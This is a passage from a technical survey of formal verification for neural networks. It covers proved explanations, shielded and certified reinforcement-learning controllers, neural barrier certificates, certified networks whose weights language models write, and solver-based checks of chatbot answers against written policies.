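An example with nine medical measurements from De Palma and colleagues suggests more caution about their view that pixels with counterexamples are clearly decisive for the answer. In the ordinary run, the verifier proved that feature 8 could vary along with features 1 to 5 without changing the answer, so the explanation did not need feature 8. In the modified run, feature 7 was unknown and also varied, and the search found a counterexample for feature 8, which would make it decisive on their view.

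### The smallest explanation

Asking for the smallest sufficient set would at least remove the effect of deletion order on size. For general neural networks, however, finding this set is much harder than finding one from which nothing can be removed. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem as Σ₂ᵖ-hard. The solver has to search over sets and, for each candidate, search over the permitted inputs to check that they all get the same answer. Under standard assumptions, the worst case needs exponentially many queries to a verifier, and each query is NP-hard.

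The problem becomes manageable if the network has a simpler structure. A neural additive model uses a separate small network for each feature and adds up the results:

f(x) = b + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + … + fn(xn)

The model outputs "yes" if the total is at least zero. Freeing a feature can lower the total by at most a fixed amount, which doesn't depend on the other features. Suppose the total is 5 and the four features can lower it by at most 1, 2, 2 and 5. Freeing the first three lowers it by at most 5, so the output stays "yes" and the fourth feature alone is a sufficient explanation. Freeing the fourth feature first could lower the total to zero, so the other three would have to stay in the explanation. Freeing the features that can lower the total least first therefore gives the smallest explanation.

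Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) turn this into an algorithm in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*. The exact lowest value of each small network is hard to compute, so a verifier narrows the possible range for each feature until the ranges no longer overlap and the features can be ordered. A binary search then finds where the margin reaches zero. The number of queries on the full model grows logarithmically with the number of features.

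The table gives the average number of features in an explanation and the average time. Bassan and colleagues compare their method with ordinary deletion, run in two different orders.

| Data | Smallest explanation | Deletion in the listed order | Deletion by sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4.0 features, 36 s | 16.6 features, 635 s | 16.3 features, 637 s |
| Credit | 3.8 features, 133 s | 12.4 features, 474 s | 3.8 features, 408 s |
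| Home-equity loans | 5.6 features, 318 s | 15.6 features, 146 s | 9.5 features, 250 s |

A doctor could read an explanation with four measurements. The method isn't always faster, since on the loan data it took more than twice as long as deletion in the listed order. But deletion didn't guarantee the smallest explanation, and on that data its explanations were much larger than the smallest possible.

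Additive models are popular because people can plot each component and see what it does. Bassan and colleagues also tested explanations based on such plots, replacing the verifier with 1,000 evenly spaced sample points per component. These explanations were shorter, with about three features, but only 31 per cent of those for credit and 25 per cent of those for loans passed a check for sufficiency. The sample points had missed narrow dips in the curves.

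An additive model can't represent cases where two features matter only in combination, which often reduces its accuracy. Refaeli and colleagues add components that depend on two or more features and prove that the problem becomes Σ₂ᵖ-hard again, even if each component uses only a small fixed number of features. This happens because a feature can now appear in several components, and its effects may cancel.

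In one example, one component uses features 1 and 2 and another uses features 2 and 3. The components contribute −2 and 3 when x2 is 0, and 3 and −2 when x2 is 1. The total is 1 either way, so x2 can vary. If we take each component's worst case separately, we get −2 − 2 = −4 and wrongly conclude that x2 must stay fixed.

One of the two methods allows this error and treats each component separately, which makes the computation feasible. Every explanation it finds is still sufficient, but it is the smallest only under the stricter condition, not necessarily under the ordinary one. The method gave smaller explanations than both kinds of deletion on only four of nine tabular datasets.

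The other method requires the groups of interacting features to be small, so that it can treat each group as a single component without error. It gave the smallest average explanation on all nine datasets and was fastest on seven. On the loan data, its explanations contained 21 per cent of the features, compared with 55 and 62 per cent for deletion. All of this work concerns tables with named columns. It does not make the smallest explanations easier to find for the image classifiers above, which have no such structure.

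### When the explanation is the safety result

A sufficient explanation of why a classifier labels an image "stop sign" is a set of pixels that guarantees the label. The verifier proves that every image that keeps those pixels and stays within ε of the original elsewhere is also labeled "stop sign". This proved specification both explains one answer and serves as a safety condition for a whole set of inputs. However, the set surrounds a single image, and the label might be wrong.

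But the two purposes conflict. If the network is locally robust at an image, the verifier can free every pixel, so the smallest explanation is empty. That is the best possible safety result for that image and distance, but it doesn't explain the answer. This probably happened often in Refaeli and colleagues' breast-cancer experiment, where the average explanation contained 1.6 per cent of the features. With the usual 30 measurements, that is about half a feature per patient, so at least half of the explanations must have been empty.

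Increasing ε brings features back into the explanation. The largest network in De Palma and colleagues' experiments had been trained to withstand changes of 0.2 on digits and 2/255 on photographs, but they computed explanations at ε = 0.25 for digits and 16/255 for photographs. A different ε would have given different explanations, and the method does not determine which ε is right for a person who wants to know why the network answered as it did.

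The distance also determines whether an explanation can expose a wrong reason. In the biased traffic signs from the work on concept rules, each image had a small rectangle whose colour revealed the class. If the free pixels could take any brightness and the rectangle alone were a sufficient explanation for "stop sign", the verifier would have proved that the network gives that answer for every image with this rectangle, including a picture of a speed limit sign. The explanation would show that this safety failure comes from the network's reliance on the rectangle.

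With ε = 0.1, the same explanation would show far less, because the proof would cover only slight changes to the sign's pixels and not an image with another sign in its place. A pixel outside the explanation can change *a little* without affecting the answer, but the network may still depend on it heavily.

An explanation that looks right doesn't rule out a shortcut either. Suppose the network answers "stop sign" if it detects the sign or the rectangle. Either is sufficient, and the deletion algorithm returns whichever it tries to free last. If that is the sign, the user sees a sensible explanation and doesn't learn about the rectangle. An engineer who suspects the rectangle can test it with one query that fixes the rectangle and frees everything else, but finding a shortcut that nobody suspects is harder.

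Background pixels can be a valid reason for a prediction. An open handwritten 4 differs from a 9 by the gap at the top, so the blank pixels in that gap help identify it as a 4. A verifier can prove that a prediction depends on background pixels, but a person has to decide whether they are a valid reason for it.

### One particular mistake

Sufficient explanations treat all wrong answers alike, even though misreading a stop sign as a speed limit of 60 is more dangerous than misreading it as "no passing". *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) presents ViTaX, a method that lets the user choose the dangerous class. ViTaX identifies the pixels that matter most for confusion with that class and how many of them can change while the network still provably resists it.

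ViTaX first ranks the pixels by how strongly a small change in each affects the score of the dangerous class. It then looks for the longest run of pixels from the top of this ranking for which a verifier can prove

lowest score for "stop" > highest score for "60",

when all the pixels in the run vary by up to ε and the rest of the image stays the same. In an example with 16 features, the condition fails for the top 16 and the top 8, holds for the top 4, fails for 6 and holds for 5. The answer is the top 5. Each test halves the remaining range, so a digit needs about ten queries where deletion needs 784.

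ViTaX varies the pixels it names and holds the others fixed, the reverse of a sufficient explanation such as VeriX's. It shows that the network will not score "60" above "stop" even if these sensitive pixels change by up to ε. It doesn't show that the named pixels are enough to keep the answer.

On digits, ViTaX selected 121 pixels on average and took 12 seconds, compared with 472 pixels and 700 seconds for VeriX. On traffic signs, it selected 31 pixels in 47 seconds, compared with 765 pixels in 26 minutes. The pixel counts are not directly comparable, because the two methods explain different things. In a test closer to sufficiency, Wang and colleagues kept the selected pixels and replaced the rest with pixels from images of the dangerous class. The traffic-sign network avoided the dangerous answer in 70 per cent of trials with ViTaX's pixels and 93 per cent with VeriX's.

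The ViTaX paper counts a smaller set as a better explanation because it is more focused. This is questionable, since ViTaX looks for the *largest* run it can prove safe. A small set can mean that the network is easily pushed towards the dangerous class, or that the verifier is weak. On one small network, an exact verifier proved the condition for an average of 130 pixels, while a faster approximate one gave a smaller set, averaging 111, only because it could prove less.

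The guarantee also covers only the comparison with the chosen class. While the named pixels vary, the network must keep ranking "stop" above "60", but its answer may change to "no passing". Wang and colleagues sometimes write that the original answer persists, which their condition does not prove, though they acknowledge this limit when discussing the method's weaknesses.

For networks of up to about 694,000 parameters, they used a different solver, CP-Star, which took less than 70 seconds per digit. They cite a paper on probabilistic robustness analysis for this solver, so those results may hold with high confidence but not be proved.

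### Pixels and people

The explanation {1, 3} for the braking car was easy to read because its features had names. A set of 457 pixels is meaningful only once someone looks at the picture and sees a shape in it, and that interpretation is not proved. The deletion algorithm could instead be run on the outputs of a network that detects pedestrians and red lights. The explanations would then be short and readable, but only as trustworthy as the network's concepts.

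There is little evidence that proved explanations help people. Bassan and colleagues (2025) call size and computing time the two most common measures for sufficient explanations. Using size relies on what they call a common assumption, that smaller explanations are easier to interpret. This assumption must have limits, because the smallest explanation is an empty one. Wang and colleagues say that studies with domain experts are still needed to find out whether their explanations help people check a model or decide how far to trust it. A useful experiment would give engineers classifiers with hidden shortcuts, like the coloured rectangles, and test whether they find more of the shortcuts with proved explanations than with sampled ones.

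## Controllers that learn alongside a checked safety proof

Marabou checked the drug-dosing network only after training had finished. Earlier versions may well have been dangerous, but they ran only on a computer. A robot that learns by trial and error on real hardware can crash before its training ends. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) presented Revel, a method that keeps every version of a controller provably safe throughout training.

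Revel uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a penalty for each, and adjusts its policy to lower the total penalty. The policy is the rule that selects an action in each state.

### A network under a shield

Suppose a robot balances a pole. The pole starts within 1 degree of upright and must never tilt by more than 2.5 degrees. If the tilt is now x, one second later it is

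1.2x + a + w,

where a is the robot's correction and w is the effect of the wind, at most 0.5 in either direction. A neural network f proposes the corrections.

A shield is a component that blocks or replaces a learned controller's action when the action could be unsafe. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a shield as the set of actions permitted in each state. Revel's shield consists of a simple fallback policy g and an inductive invariant φ, which is a set of states. φ must include every starting state and no unsafe state, and g must keep the system within φ whatever the environment does within its stated limits.

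For the pole, g(x) = −0.4x works, with φ as the set of tilts from −2.5 to 2.5. The next tilt is then 0.8x + w, which is at most 0.8 × 2.5 + 0.5 = 2.5 in either direction.

Before each action, Revel calculates every state that the network's proposal could lead to. If they all lie in φ, Revel uses the proposal; otherwise, it uses the fallback. At a tilt of 2 degrees, a correction of −1 leads to a tilt between 0.9 and 1.9, so Revel uses it. A correction of 0 could lead to a tilt of 2.9, so the fallback replaces it with −0.8.

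Either way, the next state is in φ, so by induction the pole never tilts too far. This argument holds for any network f, so Revel never has to verify a network. Verifying each new version during training would have been impractical: when Anderson and colleagues tried the best verification methods of the time on their networks, none verified any network within half an hour.

Before learning starts, Revel needs a worst-case model of the environment, such as the formula above with its limit on w, and a first fallback that has been proven safe. Anderson and colleagues built both by hand for each problem. Their models were piecewise linear, with upper and lower limits in place of functions such as sines.

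### Improving the shield

Earlier methods of this kind fixed the shield before training. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) also keeps the shield outside the learning algorithm, as a filter on its actions, which lets users choose any algorithm they like. But a cautious shield that takes no account of the learner can keep overruling a good network. Revel therefore updates the shield in a loop:

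- *Lift:* train a network to imitate the current fallback, and place it under the shield.
- *Update:* improve the network with ordinary gradient steps. The shield doesn't change, so every version is safe.
- *Project:* find a simple policy that imitates the shielded network as closely as possible and is provably safe. This becomes the new fallback, with its own φ.

The fallbacks are piecewise linear, with a separate linear formula for each region of states. During projection, the program splits a region in two, fits a formula on each side, and keeps the change if it improves the imitation.

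The program keeps the formulas safe by proving that a range of coefficients is safe all at once. With a fallback of the form a = −kx, the next tilt is (1.2 − k)x + w, which stays within 2.5 degrees for every k from 0.4 to 2. If imitating the network would lower k to 0.3, the program sets it to 0.4 instead. Before the next step, it proves a new range around the current policy.

Anderson and colleagues also prove a limit on how much worse the fallbacks are, on average, than the best possible fallback. The limit gets weaker as the shield intervenes more often, because the network learns nothing from actions it did not choose. The proof assumes that the cost is a convex function of the policy, which is rarely true in real control problems.

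### The 2020 experiments

Anderson and colleagues tested Revel on ten simulated problems and updated the shield five times in each run. They compared it with DDPG, a standard algorithm to which they added a penalty for violations, and CPO, an algorithm designed for safe learning. The table gives the average number of violations per training run for DDPG and CPO. The last column gives the share of Revel's training time spent updating the shield.

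| Problem | Unsafe event | DDPG | CPO | Time on shield (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mountain-car | Going over the wrong hill | 0 | 3.6 | 73.7 |
| road | Speeding | 0 | 0 | 90.8 |
| road-2d | Speeding | 113.4 | 70.8 | 95.1 |
| noisy-road | Speeding | 1,130.4 | 8,526.4 | 93.0 |
| noisy-road-2d | Speeding | 107.4 | 0 | 96.5 |
| obstacle | Entering the obstacle | 12.4 | 1.0 | 86.5 |
| obstacle2 | Entering the obstacle | 96 | 118.6 | 83.2 |
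| pendulum | Swinging too fast | 92.4 | 9,906 | 8.0 |
| acc (cruise control) | Hitting the car in front | 4 | 673 | 4.9 |
| car-racing | Entering the obstacle | 4,956.2 | 22.4 | 78.5 |

CPO, which is designed to avoid violations, had more of them than DDPG on half of the problems. Revel's proof rules out violations if the worst-case model is right. However, in these experiments the proof covered only a fixed number of steps from any state in φ, whereas the invariant for the pole covers any number of steps.

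The safety guarantee did not reduce performance much. Revel did about as well as DDPG or better on seven problems, and it beat CPO on four and was slightly worse on two. The comparison with a fixed shield tests the loop most directly, and Revel did better on only four of the ten problems, though by a wide margin on two of them. In obstacle2, the robot with the fixed shield turned sharply where the fallback took over, while Revel's robot went round the obstacle smoothly. In the cruise-control problem, the car with the fixed shield slowed down first, while Revel's car closed the gap faster and braked later without crashing.

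Updating the shield took a minute or two on the two problems with the simplest safety properties and up to nearly eight hours on the others.

### Verifying the learned policy itself

*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) uses a decision tree as the policy and verifies the tree directly, without a network or a shield. Each test in the tree compares one variable with a threshold, so the tree divides the states into boxes with a single action in each. The verifier passes sets of states through a model of the environment, one step at a time, and splits any set that crosses a boundary between boxes.

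If a set reaches an unsafe state, the program traces it back through its recent actions and starts half of the new training episodes from there, so that the policy practises the situations that lead to failure. VESPA's training belongs in a simulator because it deliberately includes these situations, which Revel is meant to prevent during training.

On CartPole, a standard pole-balancing problem, the verifier could at first prove an average of 63.8 safe steps. After VESPA trained the controller on counterexamples, the verifier could prove at least 92.7. The same loop without counterexamples reached at least 85.2 and took ten rounds to get as far as VESPA did in two. No run reached the goal of 200 steps, mostly because the verifier ran out of memory. The controller's average score also fell from 496 to 423, compared with 477 for the loop without counterexamples.

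In 53 of 60 runs on a mountain-car problem, VESPA produced a policy that provably reaches the goal within 200 steps from every starting position. It succeeded in 46 runs without using counterexamples, so most of the success came from repeated training and checking.

The CartPole experiments also show that a policy with a high score can still be unsafe. König and colleagues tried to verify six policies with nearly perfect scores, and none was provably safe for 200 steps. For one of them, they sampled 100 million starting states and found 12 that led to a failure. A test with 1,000 episodes would almost certainly have missed all 12.

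### Letting a network supply the proof

In Revel and VESPA, a symbolic program constructs the proof, whereas a neural certificate is a network that itself serves as the proof. According to *Neural certificates* (Giacobbe, 2025), this approach works because such a proof is much simpler to check than to find. Training finds a candidate from simulated runs, and a symbolic checker then accepts or rejects it.

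The simplest such certificate is a barrier function B, which assigns a number to every state and meets these conditions:

- B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state.
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state.
- If B(x) ≤ 0, then B is also at most 0 in the next state, whatever the environment does within its limits.

The system starts where B is at most 0 and can never leave that region, so it never becomes unsafe. *Neural Barriers* (2026) calls such a region forward invariant, though it reverses the sign, so safe states have positive values. The region plays the same role as φ in Revel.

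Suppose the pole's controller is fixed at a = −0.4x, so the next tilt is 0.8x + w. Training might propose this small network as a barrier function:

B(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 2

The two ReLUs add up to the size of the tilt, so B is at most 0 for tilts of up to 2 degrees. The first two conditions hold because B is at most −1 for starting tilts, which are within 1 degree, and above 0.5 for unsafe tilts, which exceed 2.5 degrees. For the third condition, the checker searches for a tilt of at most 2 degrees followed by one above 2 degrees. It finds x = 2 with w = 0.5, where the next tilt is 2.1, so the candidate fails.

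The training program adds this counterexample to its data and might next propose

B(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 2.5.

At the start, B is now at most −1.5, and it is still positive for every unsafe tilt. For x between 0 and 2.5, the next tilt lies between −0.5 and 0.8 × 2.5 + 0.5 = 2.5. For x between −2.5 and 0, it lies between −2.5 and 0.5. In both cases B stays at or below 0, so all three conditions hold and the controller is safe for any number of steps. Both attempts used the same controller, so a rejected certificate does not show that a controller is unsafe.

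### Bounding the probability of failure

The proof for the pole assumes a firm limit on the wind. When disturbances have no such limit, a certificate can still bound the probability of failure. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina, 2024) does this for systems that move continuously under random noise.

Their certificate is a function V that is never negative, is at most α at the start, and is at least β in every unsafe state. V must also decrease on average until the system reaches its target, which makes it a supermartingale, a random quantity whose expected future value never exceeds its present one. If the system reaches an unsafe state with probability p, the average of V is at least pβ. That average can't exceed α, so p is at most α/β.

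For a one-dimensional example, take a system whose state x shrinks at a rate equal to x while random noise of strength 0.5x disturbs it:

dx = −x dt + 0.5x dW

For a smooth function V, the average rate of change is −x·V′ + ½(0.5x)²·V″. The second term appears because the noise moves x up and down equally, but these equal moves change a curved function by different amounts, so their effects don't cancel. With V = x², the rate is −2x² + 0.25x² = −1.75x², so V decreases on average. If x starts between −1 and 1 and is unsafe when |x| ≥ 4, then α = 1 and β = 16, and the probability of failure is at most 1/16, or about 6 per cent.

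The system is much safer than that. V = x⁸ also decreases on average, at a rate of x⁸, and gives a bound of 1/4⁸, about 1 in 65,000. A poor certificate can make a good controller look dangerous, which is a reason to let training search for a better certificate.

To check a trained certificate, Neustroev and colleagues divide the states into small cells and calculate interval bounds for V and its average rate of change in each. They split any cell whose bounds are too loose. They tested the method on two systems with two variables each. One was a pendulum controlled by a network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, and each check took about 15 seconds.

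The target was a 90 per cent probability of reaching the goal without entering an unsafe state. This is modest, since a 10 per cent risk of failure would be unacceptable in an aircraft. The number of cells also grows quickly with the number of variables. The pendulum needed 400 divisions per variable, or 160,000 cells before any splitting, and a third variable would raise that to 64 million.

Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, got further by building the cells into training. Their loss adds up the worst possible violation in each cell, whereas an ordinary constraint loss measures violations at individual inputs. If their loss reaches zero, the certificate's conditions hold in every cell and the proof is complete. They can also train the controller at the same time to make it easier to certify.

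On one family of test systems, the method of Neustroev and colleagues ran out of memory at three variables. The new method handled five, but took nearly 32 hours. It also trained a controller for a three-variable model of NASA's XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft, with a proof that the controller has at least a 95 per cent probability of switching safely from near-hover to forward flight. That took about 23 hours.

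For ten variables, Kong and colleagues replace the cells with random samples. They can then state, with very high confidence, that the conditions hold on all but a small share of the states, about 0.013 per cent in their larger test. They acknowledge that the bound on failure follows only if the conditions hold on the remaining states too. Even so few states could matter a great deal if the system often passed through them.

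### Training a network inside a program

Controllers usually run inside ordinary software, whose "if" statements can leave training without a usable gradient. *Safe Neurosymbolic Learning with Differentiable Symbolic Execution* (Yang and Chaudhuri, 2022) gives a small example. A network computes y from an input x between −5 and 5. The program sets z = x + 10 if y ≤ 1, and z = x − 5 otherwise. The safety condition is z ≤ 1.

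The first branch gives values of z from 5 to 15, which are all unsafe, and the second gives values from −10 to 0, which are all safe. So the network must always output more than 1. But within each branch z doesn't depend on y, so a small change to the network's weights usually leaves z unchanged.

Differentiable symbolic execution gives each branch a probability based on the share of the network's possible outputs that lead to it. If y can lie between −2 and 2, the unsafe branch gets a probability of 3/4. The worst value of z there is 15, which exceeds the limit by 14, so the loss is 0.75 × 14 = 10.5. Raising the outputs until they lie between 0 and 2 reduces the probability to 1/2 and the loss to 7. The loss now changes with the outputs, so training can follow its gradient.

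If the exact loss is zero, the program is provably safe. But a large program has too many paths to list, so Yang and Chaudhuri estimate the loss from a sample of paths. A sample of 100 paths misses a path with a probability of 1 per cent about 37 per cent of the time, so a program with a low estimated loss still needs a separate safety proof. Yang and Chaudhuri report that their method did significantly better than DiffAI, the leading method for training verifiable networks, which could not find safe weights even for this small program.

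### Safe in the model

A shield guarantees safety but not competence. A cruise control can avoid hitting the car in front by staying far behind it, and a fallback policy can satisfy every condition on φ without doing anything useful. Revel relies on the learning algorithm for competence and does not guarantee it. This gap depends partly on what people choose to specify. The mountain-car proofs in VESPA and the certificates of Neustroev and colleagues require the controller to reach a goal, so a controller that did nothing would fail them.

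Errors in the model are harder to handle, because neither a shield nor a certificate can detect them. Suppose the wind pushes the pole by up to 0.7 instead of the 0.5 that the model assumes. With the controller a = −0.4x, a steady push of 0.7 tilts the pole from 1 degree to almost 2.7 within five seconds. The barrier function would still be a valid proof about the model with the 0.5 limit.

Engineers can allow for more wind than they expect, but this makes the proof harder. With a wind limit of 1, no range of tilts within 2.5 degrees is closed under this controller, so they would need a stronger controller. If the limits are too generous, there may be no controller that passes.

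*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) notes that most methods for training a barrier function and a controller together assume full knowledge of the system. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of shields and propose one that works with a range of possible probabilities for each event. They prove that it allows exactly the policies that are safe for the whole range. If the ranges come from data, the shield is safe only with high probability, because the data may be misleading. Anderson and colleagues list the fixed model among Revel's limitations and warn that inexpert users could feel safer than they are.

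In the experiments with Revel, VESPA and certificates, the controller also receives its state as numbers, such as an angle or a speed. If it had to find the pole in a camera image, the problem of grounding would return.

### How much a symbolic policy explains

A fallback policy for the pole could be as simple as "if the tilt is above 1 degree, correct by 0.9 times the tilt, and otherwise by 0.4 times", which an engineer can read and check by hand. But Revel's controller is the network under the shield, and the fallback only approximates what this controller does, except when the fallback itself is acting.

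In those cases, the safety condition also serves as the explanation. For example, the robot corrected the tilt by −0.8 because the network's proposal could have led to a tilt of 2.9 degrees, which is outside φ. This doesn't explain why the network made that proposal. A neural certificate is even harder to read, although one with two variables can be plotted as a map of the risk.

VESPA's decision tree is the controller, so reading it gives the actual reason for each action as a short list of comparisons. Three of the CartPole trees had a depth of 7, so they reach any action after at most seven comparisons, but a tree of that depth can have 128 leaves. Reading such a tree is also a poor way to find its mistakes. The policy that failed from 12 of 100 million starting states was also a decision tree, of depth 10.

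## Checking what language models produce against formal specifications

Nobody can yet prove open-ended properties of a large language model, such as the truth of its answers. Language models are far too large for today's verifiers, and their attention layers are hard to analyse. Even a much faster verifier would need a formal specification, and nobody has one that separates a good legal summary from a bad one.

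Researchers therefore check individual outputs, which doesn't require analysing the model's weights or covering every other output the model could produce. Each check still needs a formal specification, which in the work below comes from a reference program, a translation of a written policy, or a mathematical definition.

### Networks that a language model writes

On 2 November 2026, Takehi and colleagues at MIT published a blog post on weight-space programming, where a language model sets a neural network's weights without training the network on examples. They measured how well such networks performed but proved nothing about them. Later that month, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues asked in *Spec2Weights* (2026) when one can prove that such a network is exactly right.

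The language model receives a plain-language description of the task and a fixed network design, and writes a short Python program that calculates every weight. In the main experiment, the model could not use training data, run the network or search for weights that work, and only its first submission counted. A certifier then tries to prove that the network gives the correct answer for every input in a stated set.

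One task is the checksum on bank cards, which doubles every second digit, replaces any two-digit result with the sum of its digits, and adds everything up. The number is valid if the total ends in 0. There are 10^16 possible card numbers, too many to try one by one. But each of the 16 digits contributes between 0 and 9, so the total has just 145 possible values, and the network's hidden neurons depend only on this total. The certifier covered all 10^16 numbers in about a tenth of a second.

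Another network finds the shortest distances from a starting point on a map. It gives that point a value of 4,096. In each round, every point keeps its own value or takes a neighbour's value minus the length of the road between them, whichever is higher. A point's distance is 4,096 minus its final value. The certifier checked this update for all 17 million pairs of numbers that can occur, and induction extends the result to maps of any size. Values can't fall below zero, so the network outputs 4,096 for any greater distance. Only the proof revealed this limit, as the network had passed every test on maps of up to 200 points.

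These proofs also hold in the 32-bit arithmetic that the networks use. The weights are mostly small whole numbers or short binary fractions, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues could show that most of the networks never round. They bounded the rounding error in the others. With 16-bit arithmetic, the shortest-path network is wrong from the first step.

Twelve of the 15 networks were certified as exact, each in about a minute or less. One of these, which calculates the day of the week, passed only after a correction, because the language model had written a constant as 4 instead of 5 and every answer was off by a day. Of the other three, one calculates income tax to within $1.90, and two deal with noisy signals, for which no exact answer exists.

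For a stricter test, a random generator produced 30 new specifications. The table shows how many networks passed. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote one set of networks, and Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller open model, wrote two.

| Task | Specifications | Claude | Qwen | Qwen, with more thinking and test runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network routing | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Check digits | 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Calendars | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
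| Tax schedules | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

A pass on the tax task shows less than a pass on the other tasks. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved 25 of Claude's networks exact, but they checked the five tax networks only by testing them at every whole-dollar amount up to $2 million, and they allowed errors of up to $1. The largest error was $0.11, and none of the five was correct to the cent. Qwen's total of 25 includes its tax networks, so it is comparable to Claude's total of 30, which also includes them.

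The experiments give good reasons to prefer a proof to random testing. When the team altered single weights, tests with 20,000 random inputs missed 42 of the 567 changes that made a network wrong. The team also trained networks of the same design on examples. On the checksum, the trained networks did no better than guessing, even after more than 10 million card numbers. If one digit is missing, the other 15 do not indicate whether the number is valid, so there is no partial pattern to learn first. On Sudoku, training produced networks that recognised valid grids perfectly, and the team withdrew an earlier claim that it could not.

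The certifier compares the network with a formal version of the task, usually a reference program. In the test with 30 specifications, the reference programs came from the same session that produced the specifications. If the language model's output and the reference program reflected the same misreading of a sentence, the certifier would approve the mistake. It would also approve an outdated tax table. The networks also fail without warning outside their stated inputs, as one tax network does for incomes above about $3 million, so users need a separate input check.

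Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that, for a rule on its own, running a correct reference program is simpler than using a certified network. A certified network is useful when a chip can run only networks, or when an exact rule has to sit inside a larger learned model. The specification also explains the whole network, because it determines every output. The method works only for tasks that people can already define exactly, and the team certified no transformer. In *Program-as-Weights*, Zhang, Hotsko and colleagues (2026) also turn plain-language descriptions into small networks, but for tasks such as picking out the important lines in a computer's log, where there is no exact answer to prove.

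### Answers checked against written rules

Amazon Web Services offers a public service, Automated Reasoning checks, that tests a chatbot's answers against policies written in English, such as a company's refund policy. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and a revised version by An, Bayless and colleagues evaluates the service.

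First, a language model translates the policy into logical rules, which people can inspect and correct. This happens once per policy. For each answer from the chatbot, language models then translate the question and answer into a premise P and a conclusion C. A solver checks whether C follows from P and the rules. The main verdicts are:

- *Valid:* C must be true.
- *Invalid:* C must be false.
- *Satisfiable:* C can be true or false, so it does not follow.
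- *Impossible:* P contradicts the rules.

Three translations have to agree in meaning, which the solver also checks. If they don't, the service reports that the text is ambiguous.

In one example, a park charges $50, or $37.50 in the low season. Seniors get 40 per cent off but pay a $10 processing fee, and a 10 per cent tax applies at the end. Visitors can pay up to half the fee with credits that cost $0.60 and are worth $1, but the senior discount then falls to 25 per cent. A senior with $35.40 asks a chatbot whether that is enough in the low season, and it answers no.

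Without credits, the fee is 0.6 × 37.50 + 10 = $32.50, or $35.75 with tax, which is too much. With credits, the fee rises to 0.75 × 37.50 + 10 = $38.125, but 15 credits cost $9 and cover $15 of the fee. The visitor therefore spends 9 + 23.125 = $32.125, or $35.34 with tax, and can get in, so the verdict is "satisfiable". The solver returns one case with 15 credits, where the visitor can enter, and one without credits, where the visitor cannot. Anthropic's language models Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 had both accepted the chatbot's answer.

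The counterexample proves that the answer doesn't follow and also explains why, by showing the user what the chatbot missed. For a "valid" or "invalid" verdict, the solver returns the rules that determine it, and someone else can check them with a theorem prover. The counterexample and the rules explain why the policy does or doesn't support the answer, but not why the chatbot gave it.

### What 99.4 per cent soundness means

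An and colleagues report soundness of 99.4 per cent, but they define soundness differently from verification researchers, as the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals. A checker that never approved anything would score 100 per cent. They acknowledge that the measure rewards abstention and report it together with recall, the share of correct answers that the checker approves.

They tested the service three times on each of 563 question-answer pairs about 59 documents, for a total of 1,689 decisions. No human corrected the policy translations. For comparison, they asked language models to judge the answers directly. SelfCheckGPT compares an answer with other answers a language model gives to the same question. LINC, like Amazon's service, translates text into logic for a solver. Some of the wrong answers in the table are wrong only because they omit a necessary condition.

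| Method | Correct answers approved (of 1,131) | Wrong answers approved (of 558) | Share of approvals that were wrong (%) | "Soundness" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, three translations agree | 169 | 10 | 5.6 | 99.4 |
| Amazon, two of three agree | 191 | 14 | 6.8 | 99.2 |
| Amazon, one translation | 317 | 27 | 7.8 | 98.4 |
| Three language-model judges agree | 366 | 30 | 7.6 | 98.2 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 976 | 118 | 10.8 | 93.0 |
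| LINC | 75 | 1 | 1.3 | 99.9 |

Amazon's service withheld approval from 85 per cent of the correct answers. When it did approve an answer, it was wrong about once in 18 times, which is a more useful number for a customer who sees the word "valid". When three language models acted as judges without formal logic and all approved an answer, they were wrong about once in 13 times. That difference could easily be chance, because Amazon's service made only ten wrong approvals. Most of its advantage in "soundness" over the judges comes from approving less than half as many answers. LINC made only one wrong approval, but it failed to produce a verdict in 696 cases.

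Amazon also ran the evaluation itself, on a test set that is not public. The team made most of the wrong answers mechanically, for example by deleting a condition or changing "yes" to "no", and notes that real chatbots may make different mistakes.

When the service doesn't approve an answer, a language model can use the solver's feedback to revise it. In a test with policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9 to 46 per cent. These approvals are the service's own verdicts, so they don't show how many of the revised answers were correct. A smaller test used 14 questions that people had marked as unanswerable from the documents, and the service approved one revised answer. The same revision and approval process let through nine when it relied on agreement among three language-model judges instead.

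### Errors in translation

The solver makes no logical mistakes if its program is correct, so most wrong approvals must come from the translation. *Position* (2026), a paper on neural networks that solve constraint problems, argues that a learned translator in front of a sound solver keeps the solver's guarantee, whereas a learned judge can only be right with some probability. This is true for the formal claim that the solver receives, but the customer cares about the English claim, and the Amazon results show that the verdict on that claim is still only right with some probability. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026), which describes a similar method for computer programs, avoids calling the result end-to-end verification because nobody has proved the translations correct.

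Counting wrong verdicts probably undercounts bad translations, since one can lead to the right verdict by luck. *LEANGUARD* (2026) cites separate work on detecting such cases.

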